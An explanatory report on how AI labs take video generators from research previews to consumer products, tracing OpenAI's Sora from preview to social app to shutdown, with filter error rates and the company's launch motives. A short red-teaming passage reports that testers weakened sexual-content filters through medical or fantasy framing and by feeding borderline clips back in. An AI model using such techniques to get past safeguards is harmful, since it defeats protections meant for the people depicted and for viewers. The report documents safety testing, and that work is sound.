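# Why AI labs turn video generators into consumer products, and whether the safeguards hold

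## What are the steps between a research preview and a consumer product?

A text-to-video model is AI that turns a written description, and sometimes a picture, into a short video clip. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies have built such models since 2022. Developers have usually presented their models first as research, with a page of sample clips, and opened them to the public later. OpenAI previewed Sora, turned it into a social app and shut it down in just over two years.

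People can use realistic video generators to put a stranger's face into a scene that never happened, or to pass off an invented event as news. Developers therefore add filters and expand access gradually. Computing costs are another reason for the gradual release.

### How a video model works, and why a clip is expensive

Most video models generate the whole clip at once, unlike language models, which write an answer piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it. They start from random static and remove a little of the noise at each of many steps until a picture emerges, a process called diffusion. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report that accompanied the first Sora samples, describes the other steps. One network compresses the video, and the system cuts the compressed version into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture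 for a short stretch of time. The model handles these "spacetime patches" much as a language model handles tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. A decoder then turns the cleaned-up patches back into pixels.

At every step the model relates each patch to every other patch in the clip, an operation known as attention. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a podcast interview by a venture capital firm, the head of the Sora team, Bill Peebles, credited this with keeping objects consistent: a dog that walks behind a tree can come out looking like the same dog. It is also where most of the cost lies. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out the arithmetic for Wan2.1, a widely used model that anyone can download. The number of patches is

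ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

where T is the number of frames and H and W are the height and width in pixels. A clip of 81 frames at 720 × 1280, about five seconds long, comes to some 76,000 patches. The work of attention grows with the square of ℓ, so once attention dominates, a clip twice as long costs about four times as much, and doubling both height and width costs about sixteen times as much.

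The model repeats all of that work at every step. *Kaleido* (2026), a paper on hardware for video models, puts the usual number of steps at 30 to 100, though newer methods need only 4 to 10. Dai, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *WaveAlign* that a video model cannot store and reuse its earlier work, as a language model does with earlier words, because every patch changes at every step. They report that the smaller version of Wan2.1 needs more than five minutes to make the five-second clip on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Chat requests also share hardware better than video requests do. Operators typically run video requests one at a time, according to *Beyond Few-Step Inference* (2026). In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran up to 512 chat requests together on a single chip.

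Chung and colleagues also measured energy use. An ordinary chat answer used 184 joules on average and an answer with long step-by-step reasoning used 4,625, while a single video used between 26,000 and 1.16 million. A video therefore used roughly 140 to 6,300 times as much energy as an ordinary chat answer, and 6 to 250 times as much as a reasoning answer. The better-known figure of 2,000 times, from Delavande and colleagues, falls within the first range, but they compared their own measurement of unoptimised code with a text figure from an earlier study. Both teams tested downloadable models. Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable measurements for Sora, so the exact multiple for a commercial product is uncertain, although video clearly uses more energy than text.

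### The steps, from samples to platform

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Wider access lets outsiders study a system better but gives the developer less control over it. The levels describe technical access, so an app with a thousand invited users and one with a hundred million both count as "hosted" if the model stays on the company's servers. For consumer video, the audience matters as much as the access, so the steps below divide Solaiman's middle levels more finely. Developers skip some steps and take others out of order.

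At first the developer publishes only samples or a paper. It learns how the public, rivals and possible customers react, but very little about misuse, because nobody outside the company can enter a prompt. Outsiders also learn little about the model. OpenAI left the model's details out of its 2024 report, and Solaiman points out that a company can pick flattering samples, or avoid awkward ones by showing only animals and silhouettes. Publishing does, however, give rivals the underlying idea. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that Sora had popularised diffusion transformers for video, and that most competing models in the United States and China now use them.

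The developer next gives access to chosen testers, usually artists, film-makers and safety specialists. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 users from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in the nine months before Sora went on sale. The company learned from them that professionals wanted more freedom around sensitive subjects than it allowed in ChatGPT. Testers are few and known by name, and the developer can cut them off, but it cannot fully stop them from sharing a login or a file. Stability AI began with limited access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the model itself leaked 12 days later.

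Selling access to adults brings in customers with no special tie to the company. Their payments show how much they value the product and help limit how many videos they generate. When OpenAI opened Sora to adults in December 2024, it also restricted uploads of people's faces. But once customers can download clips, the company can't see the context in which other people watch them. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is harmless as fiction but becomes disinformation if someone posts it as a current event, a difference that can't be detected by filtering prompts.

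An invitation-only app adds a social feed while still letting the developer control how fast it grows. The developer also learns how people use the app. Rohan Sahai, who led the Sora product team, told Sequoia Capital that almost everyone who got past the invitation code made a video on the first day, that people made something on about 70% of return visits, and that about 30% of users posted to the feed. Paid testers could not have shown this. But the developer can no longer control how users influence one another. Anyone can copy and alter a popular video, and wording that gets past the filters can spread the same way.

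Once the app opens to everybody, the developer has to deal with unusual and hostile users. Rare failures become easier to see and more numerous as use grows. Sahai put Sora's output at almost seven million generations a day; if one in ten thousand broke the rules and got through, that would be almost 700 a day. The company can still change a filter or remove a feature for all users overnight, but it no longer chooses who uses the app, and each new user adds to its computing costs unless it sets limits.

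A developer interface, or API, lets other companies build the model into their own software, where they design what users see and deal with them directly. Sahai described it as a way to serve film studios and other specialised customers without designing a separate product for each. The model's owner can still log requests, limit their number and revoke a customer's access, which is why Solaiman considers this level of access favourable for supervised research.

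A company that already owns a social network, a video site or a search engine can also put the generator inside it. The company can then observe people who didn't seek out an AI tool and compare their behaviour with years of earlier data. But it loses the natural limit that a separate app places on the generator's early reach, because the platform has an audience from the first day, along with children's accounts, advertisers and established ways of making a post spread.

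Publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, falls outside this sequence. Researchers can examine such a model far more thoroughly, but users can also remove its filters, and the developer cannot recall the files.

### Red teaming, filters and their error rates

Before and during these steps, developers pay or invite people to try to make the product produce output it shouldn't, a practice called red teaming. For the first Sora, testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. They found that medical, science-fiction or fantasy settings weakened the protections against sexual content until OpenAI added more protections. They also found that they could make the most troubling clip the filters would allow, then feed it back in to make something a single prompt could not produce.

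The developer reports such findings in a system card, its published account of a product's risks, tests and safeguards. A card can be detailed and candid, but the developer chooses what goes into it and wants to launch the product.

Most of the safeguards in a system card are filters. Some check the prompt and any uploaded picture before the model starts, and others check the finished result before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes automatic checks on video frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene, with a final check by a reasoning model trained on the company's rules. OpenAI used much the same checks for its still-image product, ChatGPT Images 2.0. Video has a small advantage over still images because the checks can run while the user is waiting for the clip anyway, but a clip blocked at the end has already used up its computing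 time.

Every filter lets through some requests that break the rules and blocks some harmless ones, and developers count both kinds of mistake. Suppose a test contains 100 rule-breaking requests and 1,000 harmless ones. If the filter blocks 90 of the rule-breaking requests and 10 of the harmless ones, it has made 10 mistakes of each kind.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of violating items that the filter catches | 90 of 100, or 90% |
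| Precision | Share of blocked items that really broke a rule | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the filter blocks | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |

If the same filter receives 100 bad requests among 100,000 harmless ones, which is closer to everyday traffic, its recall and over-refusal rate stay the same. But it now blocks 1,000 harmless requests along with the 90 bad ones, so its precision drops to about 8%. A good precision score on a test full of bad requests is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter will wrongly block ordinary users.

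A developer can usually raise a filter's recall by making it stricter, but the filter then blocks more harmless requests. The Sora 2 card reports recall as "not_unsafe" and the share of harmless requests allowed through as "not_overrefuse". Of the six categories, self-harm has the highest recall, 99.70%, and the lowest "not_overrefuse" score, 94.60%, which means the filter wrongly blocked more than one in twenty harmless requests in that category. OpenAI calculated these figures from thousands of adversarial prompts written by red teamers, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use of the app.

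The first Sora card reports an "accuracy" of 97.59% for nudity and suggestive content, but this figure is recall, because the card's formula divides the violating samples caught by all violating samples. It doesn't measure how often acceptable content was blocked. The card's test on pictures of children also covers false alarms. The classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of minors, a recall of about 98%, and flagged 1,921 images in all, a precision of about 81%. Most of the false alarms were cartoons and other fictional images of children, which OpenAI meant to allow.

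### From staged release to iterative deployment

The practice of releasing models in stages owes much to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. The name "staged release" came in a May update, when OpenAI, as MIT Technology Review put it, revised its stance on withholding. The company published a somewhat larger version, gave selected partners the biggest ones to study, and explained that the gaps between stages would give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects.

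In principle, each further stage was conditional. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the version then available could change the plan. It released four sizes of the model over nine months, and anyone could keep a copy of each. With video generators, the stages are mostly different audiences rather than different model sizes, and the model stays on the company's servers.

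OpenAI now prefers the term "iterative deployment", which means releasing a product early and adjusting it and its safeguards based on what the company observes. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, this is a break with 2019, when the company pictured advanced AI arriving in one sudden jump and so treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". If progress is gradual, OpenAI argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

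Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the May 2019 update, disputes that history. He argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He has a stake in how people remember the episode, but the 2019 text supports him. In it, OpenAI listed evidence of how people were using the smaller model among the factors behind its May decision.

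Under staged release, the developer held back the stronger version while others examined the weaker one, because it could not take back a published file. Iterative deployment instead relies on the public's use of the product for much of the examination. The Decoder remarks that this view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy, which is true but does not make the view wrong. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted app within hours. The argument for launching early therefore depends on whether the company notices a harm and acts on it before the clips have spread beyond its reach.

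## How did OpenAI take Sora from preview to social app to closure?

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, began selling it to adults that December, and launched a social app built around a second version, Sora 2, in September 2025. Less than six months later, it announced that it was closing the whole product. The audience grew at nearly every step, but the rules did not steadily loosen. For example, when OpenAI let in teenagers and non-paying users, it also banned video uploads, which it had allowed for subscribers to the first version.

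| Date | Who gained access | Main limits | What became looser | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Feb 2024 | Red teamers and chosen artists | No public use | – | Outside feedback; public awareness |
| 9 Dec 2024 | Paying adults, except in most of Europe | Uploads of people only in a small pilot | Public sale | Time for society to develop norms |
| 28 Feb 2025 | Paying adults in the UK, the EU and nearby countries | As before | Countries | None stated |
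| 30 Sept 2025 | Invited iPhone users in the US and Canada, including teenagers | No video uploads, no photos of real people | Free use; lower age limit; users' own likenesses | Fun with friends |
| 6 Oct 2025 | Developers | No real people at all | Use in other companies' software | Reaching specialised customers |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Five Asian countries by this date; no invitation needed in four countries | No real people in uploaded videos | Videos of animals and objects | None stated |
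| 4 Nov 2025 | Android users in seven countries | As before | Platform | None stated |
| 18 Dec 2025 | Ten Latin American countries | As before | Countries | Support for local creators |
| By 23 Mar 2026 | No new group | Users must attest consent | Photos of family and friends | Stronger safeguards, without test results |
| 26 Apr 2026 | App and website close | | | Computing demand; robotics research |
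| 24 Sept 2026 | Developer interface closes | | | As above |

### The preview and the artists' protest

At first the public could only watch sample clips, some up to a minute long. On *Sora*, the web page that presented them, OpenAI said it wanted feedback from outsiders and wanted people to know what AI would soon be able to do. It had not publicly committed to a product. It described safety steps it would take before making Sora available, but promised C2PA metadata, signed information about a file's origin, only "if we deploy the model". It also said that a product's filters would reject requests for things such as celebrities' likenesses and other people's intellectual property.

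The 300 or so early users made an average of about 1,700 requests each over the next nine months. Their feedback led to one of the first relaxations of a safeguard. Artists told OpenAI that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so the company decided to let paying users download clips without it. The files still carried C2PA metadata, but viewers need software to read that. OpenAI did not cite any finding that the watermark was unnecessary for safety.

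On 26 November 2024 a group of these testers protested by putting a working version of Sora on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for the public to use. They posted it under the name "PR-Puppets". In an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", they wrote that OpenAI had lured them into "art washing", or using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) describes their complaints that hundreds of artists had tested the system and looked for errors without fair pay, and that the company wanted to approve every video before they posted it. The group did not object to AI art itself, and recommended several open models to other artists.

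OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, that artists had no duty to give feedback, and that it had offered them free access, grants and events. It asked them only to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private. This does not contradict the complaint, because a voluntary programme can still give a company cheap testing and good publicity. OpenAI's quoted replies also did not address the rule on approving videos.

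The protesters had not obtained the model itself. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the code, found that it sent requests to OpenAI's own servers using stored login data, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could therefore end the leak by cutting off access, which Stability AI could not do when the Stable Diffusion files leaked in 2022. OpenAI did so for all the artists about three hours after the leak began, according to Quartz. A spokesperson told Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". OpenAI paused access in response to unauthorised sharing, and did not report that anyone had made harmful videos during those hours.

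### The first sale, and limits on real faces

Thirteen days later OpenAI put Sora on sale. It had not publicly linked the date to the protest, and The Decoder had already mentioned reports that a faster version was coming. That version, Sora Turbo, made clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the preview's maximum.

ChatGPT Plus subscribers got Sora at no extra charge and could make up to 50 videos a month at the lowest resolution, or fewer at higher resolutions. The more expensive Pro plan allowed ten times as much use. Users had to be 18 or older. OpenAI said in *Sora is here* (2024) that it was releasing the model at that point so that society could explore its possibilities and help develop norms and safeguards.

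OpenAI blocked sexual deepfakes and sexual material involving children. Its software also rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures and change requests for a living artist's style. Customers could upload pictures and videos as starting material, but only a small pilot group could upload any that showed people, and that group could not upload images of minors.

The strict treatment of faces is the clearest case in Sora's history of a rule that followed a reported safety finding. Red teamers had found that a harmless upload could be turned into erotic, violent or deepfake material. OpenAI responded with stronger filters and stricter moderation of uploads with people in them. It gave a more general reason for the pilot, saying that artists valued the feature but the potential for abuse was too great to give it to everyone at once. OpenAI promised to widen the pilot as its protections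 against deepfakes improved. Its Sora 2 card, published almost ten months later, does not include the pilot's findings.

At launch, OpenAI offered Sora wherever ChatGPT was available except the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Those countries got it on 28 February 2025 (Gray, 2026, *Sora UK 2026*). OpenAI never gave a specific reason for the delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said only that new products would generally reach Europe later. European data and AI rules may have played a part, but nothing OpenAI published confirms this.

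### The Sora 2 app

On 30 September 2025, a week after giving the app to all its staff, OpenAI released it to invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada. People with an invitation could also use Sora 2 on the website. OpenAI charged nothing at first, and ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use a higher-quality version, Sora 2 Pro.

Unlike the first paid version, this release required no subscription. It also lowered the minimum age from 18 to 13, but OpenAI applied stricter filters to teenagers and limited how much they could scroll. Making videos of real people, which OpenAI had previously limited to a small pilot, became central to the product through a new feature called "cameo". Users recorded a short video to confirm their identity and capture their likeness, then chose who could put them into clips. After the celebrity-video company Cameo sued over the name, OpenAI renamed the feature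 "characters".

In other ways OpenAI became stricter. At launch, it did not accept video uploads and restricted photos showing a realistic person. It also blocked videos of real people who had not made a cameo and prevented users from generating public figures from text descriptions. Paying users of the first version could download clips without a visible watermark, but every Sora 2 video carried one at launch, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). The company presented these limits as precautions against deception and the misuse of likenesses. It reported that testers' findings had shaped its filters, but did not connect the ban on video uploads to a particular result.

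OpenAI gave two explanations for the invitations. The system card lists them among the measures for a gradual, safe release. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora team's announcement, gives a social reason: people should "come in with your friends". Both can be true, since slowing growth also gives moderators time to react. But the social reason would apply even if the product had no safety problems, so the invitations are weak evidence that a safety concern set the pace.

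### More countries, Android and developers

OpenAI let developers try Sora 2 from 6 October, as it had announced, less than a week after the app appeared. The rules were stricter than in the app. Flora's *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), release notes from a company that built the model into its own software, lists what the developer interface rejected: real people, uploaded pictures with human faces, copyrighted characters and music, and anything unsuitable for viewers under 18. Developers therefore had no equivalent of cameos. But OpenAI had promised visible watermarks only for clips downloaded from its own site or app, so viewers of developers' videos had no such assurance.

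On 30 October OpenAI relaxed its rules on who could join Sora and what they could upload. It dropped the invitation requirement "for a limited time" in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and opened the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025). The same update ended a month-long complete ban on video uploads by letting users turn videos of animals and objects, but not people, into reusable characters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025) overstates the feature, describing it as working with any video from the user's phone. OpenAI had said at launch that its restrictions might change, but it published no findings from that month to explain why it relaxed this one.

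OpenAI released an Android version on 4 November in the seven countries where the iPhone app was then available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) describes it as invitation-only at first, which is hard to reconcile with the waiver of a few days earlier. Less than two months after the launch, Chedraoui found for CNET that people in the four countries with the waiver could still join without a code, and that OpenAI still called the offer temporary.

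The free allowance is harder to trace because OpenAI launched with "generous limits" and gave no number. It wrote that its only plan for making money was to let people pay for an extra video when demand exceeded its computing capacity. By the time of Chedraoui's article, users who reached a daily cap could pay to continue. The first version had instead required a subscription, which included a fixed monthly allowance. In both cases OpenAI linked the limits to computing power and cost, not to safety.

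The app last expanded to new countries on 18 December 2025, when it opened in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. La Nación's *Sora, la aplicación de ChatGPT que permite generar videos* reports that it was available there on the web, iPhone and Android from the first day. OpenAI said it opened the app in Argentina to support a "vibrant" creative community.

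That makes 17 countries in all. Gizmodo's *Can You Access Sora 2 Outside the US and Canada in 2026?* (2026) counts only seven because it leaves out the Latin American launch. It also lists all of Europe (including the UK), Australia and India as places that never got the app. Gray gives the same account of the UK, but also in Gizmodo, so the two articles are not independent. This evidence is thin because it comes from an outlet that missed ten other countries, but no known launch included any of these places. Brazil, the largest country in Latin America, was not on the December list either.

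People in many of these places could still use the first Sora on the web, but having a different country list for each version caused confusion. In *International Sora access help*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, subscribers in India and South Africa complained that the site showed Sora as unavailable in their country, although OpenAI listed both countries as supported. An OpenAI employee explained that the list applied to Sora 1, while Sora 2 was then available only in the United States and Canada. One customer got in through a button leading back to "the old Sora". OpenAI did not publish its reasons for choosing the countries it did.

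### The final changes and the closure

In September 2025 OpenAI promised that Sora 1 would remain available and that users' work would stay in their libraries, but it withdrew Sora 1 in the United States on 13 March 2026. In a forum notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, OpenAI told customers to download anything they wanted to keep because it would remove all their images and videos. The notice gave no reason for the withdrawal. For the product's last six weeks, Americans could use only Sora 2, while people in Britain could use only Sora 1.

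Ten days after that withdrawal, OpenAI published a revised account of its safeguards, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). By then users could make videos from photos of family and friends. They had to attest that everyone in the picture had agreed, and OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, with further limits when a photo showed a child. Even so, this was a considerable change, because OpenAI now relied on the uploader's word, whereas the person shown in a cameo had made the recording and given permission personally.

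OpenAI linked the change to its continuing work on Sora's "guardrails", but it did not publish error rates for the new feature or results from the earlier pilot. Although the protections against deepfakes may have improved, outsiders had no figures to judge whether they met the condition OpenAI had set in December 2024.

OpenAI made two smaller changes between the September and March texts without pointing out or explaining them in the revised version. According to the September text, all videos carried a visible watermark. The March text changed this to "many" videos, although OpenAI promised a watermark on every shared video made from a photo of a person. OpenAI had also designed the original feed to be suitable for teenagers, even when adults were watching. The March text describes a feed for all users, with harmful or unsuitable material filtered out of teenagers' accounts.

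It also did not mention that Sora was about to close. The next afternoon, 24 March, OpenAI announced on X that it was "saying goodbye to Sora" and would give the dates later. It had been releasing updates until that week, according to VentureBeat (2026). In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson attributed the decision to growing demand for computing power, without citing a safety finding, and said that the team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

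The app and website closed on 26 April, a month after the announcement and almost seven months after the app's launch. Developers had until 24 September, probably because they had to rebuild products that depended on Sora, but OpenAI did not say so. Microsoft removed Sora videos from its Copilot software for businesses in late June. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI told users how to export their videos before it permanently deleted them, and let them spend leftover credits on Codex, its coding tool.

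The model may return in another form. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video tools for film-makers. Its founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, according to a Chinese account of the report, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the trained model.

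## Why do labs launch video generators to the public?

OpenAI gave Sora 2 away free even though it knew that video was expensive to generate. Executives, reporters and analysts have proposed six reasons for the launch: rivalry with Google and Meta, the popularity of the cameo feature among OpenAI's staff, a wish to give society time to adapt, research on simulating the physical world, the hope of a large audience and its money, and the ambitions of OpenAI's leaders and researchers. Several can be true at once because they explain different decisions. The simulation research best explains why OpenAI built the model. Altman's interest in social media helps explain why the company built an app around it, and the cameo feature explains the app's form. The timing of the launch, in September 2025, is harder to explain.

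Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, and nearly everyone who supplied it had a stake. The Sora team gave its fullest account on a podcast from Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor, where a host praised the team for its care. Altman explained the launch to another venture firm in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, and to a business newsletter in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. All three interviews took place while the app was successful. The main outside account, Jin and Toonkel's (2026) Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, appeared five days after OpenAI announced the closure. It relies partly on unnamed people, and by then insiders had reason to distance themselves from the project.

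### Rivalry with Google and Meta

People get more out of a social app when their friends are on it, so a company that expects a rival to launch one has a reason to launch first, even with an unfinished product. Altman thinks OpenAI has benefited from a head start before. He told Stratechery that some very big technology companies misstepped after ChatGPT appeared, which let OpenAI build an advantage before they recovered.

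The launches of autumn 2025 came close together. Maginative's *OpenAI launches Sora 2* reports that Google had recently cut the price of its video model, Veo 3, and added sharper output and the vertical format used on phones. Meta announced Vibes, its feed of AI videos, the week before OpenAI launched the Sora app, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI gave the app to all its staff that same week, released it on 30 September, and opened the model to developers six days later. Maginative saw the new model as OpenAI's answer to Google and two smaller video companies, Runway and Luma, and the app as a way to win distribution.

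That reading is inferred from timing, and other dates weaken it. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that work on the app began around 4 July, about twelve weeks before Vibes appeared. OpenAI therefore didn't build the app in response to Vibes. Meta's announcement could still have affected the release date, but no public evidence shows that it did. The companies may have reacted to the same developments, since the models were improving quickly and people had already been eager to put themselves into pictures with OpenAI's image generator.

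Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora who had spent about seven years at Instagram, said he was "never actually that afraid of competitive pressure" while building the app. He thought a rival would have struggled to arrive at the same product because the team's design decisions built on one another and became obvious only in hindsight. He said this after the app had reached the top of Apple's App Store, when it was easier to be confident. He was also discussing whether others could match the design, not whether executives wanted to launch before them.

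The evidence that OpenAI launched Sora mainly to beat its rivals is mixed. Dimson called the work "a pretty crazy sprint", but OpenAI began with invitations in two countries. A company focused on its rivals would probably have let in as many people as it could, though a shortage of computing power could have prevented that. The effect of rivalry on Sora's closure is better documented. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, a summary of the Journal's findings, attributes the decision largely to pressure from Anthropic, a competitor in coding and business software.

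### A feature that caught on

The Sora team says the app grew out of play within a group at OpenAI that was trying out social uses of AI. OpenAI had aimed the first Sora at people who make videos semi-professionally. The group, which worked separately, had made many prototypes that Dimson called "quite bad". It became interested when it played with OpenAI's image generator before the generator's release. Colleagues altered one another's pictures in long chains: one person made a duck, the next put it on someone's head, and another turned the scene upside down. Each step took only a sentence, which was less effort than making or altering something on an ordinary social network.

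In July the team started with a plain full-screen video feed with sound, then brainstormed ways for people to build on one another's clips. One idea was the cameo, which Dimson didn't expect to work. Within days of its arrival, the team's internal feed was all cameos, and a week later, Sahai said, "This is still all we do." The team wondered at first whether this was good and whether anyone outside would care, then decided that seeing friends gave the videos a human quality that most AI clips lacked. Sahai doubted that the team would have launched a feed of AI videos without that quality.

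If he is right, the cameo was a condition of the launch. By Dimson's account, the team committed to a video app before it had any such feature, so the cameo was not the reason OpenAI began. He said the team started because the research had begun to show "this is something that people will really want". He had little evidence from outsiders for that. Colleagues who knew one another and had built the app filled the early feed, and they were especially likely to enjoy it. OpenAI's launch post said employees were making new friends at the company through the feature, but they had had the app for only about a week.

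The figures the team quotes most often date from after the launch, so they can't explain the decision to launch. Sahai's figure of 70% is easy to misread because it counts return visits rather than users. A small group that returned every day could account for much of that percentage even if most people never came back. Altman told Stratechery that 30-something percent of active users were "active creators" in the first few days, compared with the old rule of thumb that about 1% of people on a social site make things. He did not define the term, and he may have meant people who posted to the feed, for whom Sahai gave a similar figure.

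OpenAI committed to an app store launch, a developer version and quick expansion to other countries before it knew whether strangers would like the feature as much as its staff did, or still like it after a month. A company that launched mainly because a feature had caught on with its staff would want to know both, and an invitation-only release is a reasonable way to find out. The app's user numbers later fell by about half.

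### Giving society time to adapt

Peebles gave Sequoia Capital a more ambitious reason, saying that OpenAI wanted society and the technology to develop together instead of "dropping bombshells on the world" after each research breakthrough. He compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT, because it was good enough for ordinary people to use but far less capable than the models to come. He expects people to one day have digital copies of themselves that carry out tasks and report back. He argued that releasing Sora 2 early would let people get used to this idea and work out rules for it while the copies could do little more than appear in funny videos.

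Altman made a similar case to a16z, but about a more immediate danger. He said the world would very soon have to deal with video models that can "deepfake anyone", and that video affects people more strongly than text. He cited OpenAI's own experience with ChatGPT. The company had talked for years about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but the public paid little attention until people could try ChatGPT.

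The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that strong video models are coming whatever OpenAI does; otherwise, the release creates part of the problem it is supposed to prepare people for. This is fairly safe, since Google and several Chinese companies had capable models of their own. The second is that people learn more by using a generator than by hearing about one. The ChatGPT example gives this some support, although a person who makes funny clips of friends may learn how good the technology is without getting any better at spotting a fake from a stranger. The third is that the weaker model does less harm than it prevents later, and nobody has good evidence on this. In the same interview, Altman said he expected "some really bad stuff to happen" because of AI, and that society would develop guardrails in response.

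OpenAI appears to have learned from the release. Soon after the launch, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1*, a post on his blog, that the company had discussed rights holders' concerns at length beforehand but could now "do more than just theorize". He promised rights holders finer control over the use of their characters. He later told Stratechery that they reacted to video quite differently from still images, and that he did not know why. This shows OpenAI adapting to complaints, which is one half of Peebles's argument. The other half is that the public adapts too, and OpenAI published no measure of that.

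If adaptation had been the main purpose, OpenAI would have had reason to test whether users became better at recognising fakes, publish what it learned from each stage of the release, and base the next stage on those findings. It relaxed several restrictions without publishing findings. The argument for adaptation does not require a social network either. A free website with a few clips a day would also have shown people what was possible, with less pressure to produce material that spreads. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that after OpenAI announced the closure, civil society critics complained that people had no redress for the app's "reverberating" harms. Peebles had left vague who would bear the harm while society learned, and the critics were objecting to this.

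The idea of releasing early is much older than the app, so OpenAI probably did not invent it as an excuse. But it could justify launching almost any product at almost any time, so it explains little about this launch.

### Simulating the physical world

OpenAI's researchers wanted to build a world simulator, a model that can predict what happens next because it has learned how objects and people behave. Peebles and his colleague Tim Brooks joined the company in early 2023 with that aim, according to Jin and Toonkel, and OpenAI placed Sora in a "world simulation" team apart from the researchers who built its language models. The researchers hope that a model has to work out some physics to produce believable video. In its Sora 2 launch post, OpenAI gave the example of a basketball player who misses a shot. Earlier models tended to move the ball into the hoop anyway, because the user had asked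 for a basket, whereas in Sora 2 the ball bounces off the backboard. A simulator must be able to show failure before engineers can train robots in it or scientists can use it for experiments.

Peebles believes such experiments will become possible after one more large improvement in the models. He suggested that video alone might be enough to build a general simulator, although he thought some physical experience would help. Altman told a16z that Sora doesn't look relevant to AGI on the surface, but that he would bet on world models mattering more than people think.

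All this is good evidence about why OpenAI trained the model. It is much weaker evidence about why the company put the model in an app, because a research project doesn't need a feed, invitations or a recommendation system. OpenAI's wording suggests that the app was a by-product, and that people could "have a lot of fun with the models we're building" on the way to general-purpose simulation.

Peebles offered one link between the social app and the simulator. He described the cameo as the simplest way for users to give Sora information about themselves, and expected them to share more until the model understood their relationships and upbringing. The app would become a "mini alternate reality" in which digital copies of people met, did office work and entertained one another. On this view, the app was an early version of the simulator and would supply the information about people that the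 simulator needed. However, Peebles gave this explanation after the launch, and Dimson said on the same podcast that the story was "never as linear" as it might seem.

The two aims could also conflict. Peebles acknowledged that the team sometimes chose training data to make the model more fun, even if that made it somewhat less realistic. People love generating anime, but a model learns little about aerodynamics from a cartoon dragon. He thought simplified drawings of people walking through a scene might still be useful, though.

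OpenAI has since closed the app and moved the team to world models for robotics, so it evidently believed the research could continue without public users. If OpenAI had launched the app mainly for simulation research, it would have had to consider consumers' clips or feedback valuable to that research, and it would have been reluctant to give them up.

### An audience, and the problem of paying for it

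Reporters saw a commercial motive from the first day. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, described the app as a bid for people who watched short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's services. A company that holds people's attention can sell advertising or subscriptions, and its popularity impresses investors even before it earns anything. OpenAI wanted a large audience. Sahai spoke of a consumer audience on the scale of ChatGPT, which then had 800 million weekly users, and Altman compared the launch to ChatGPT's, according to Jin and Toonkel.

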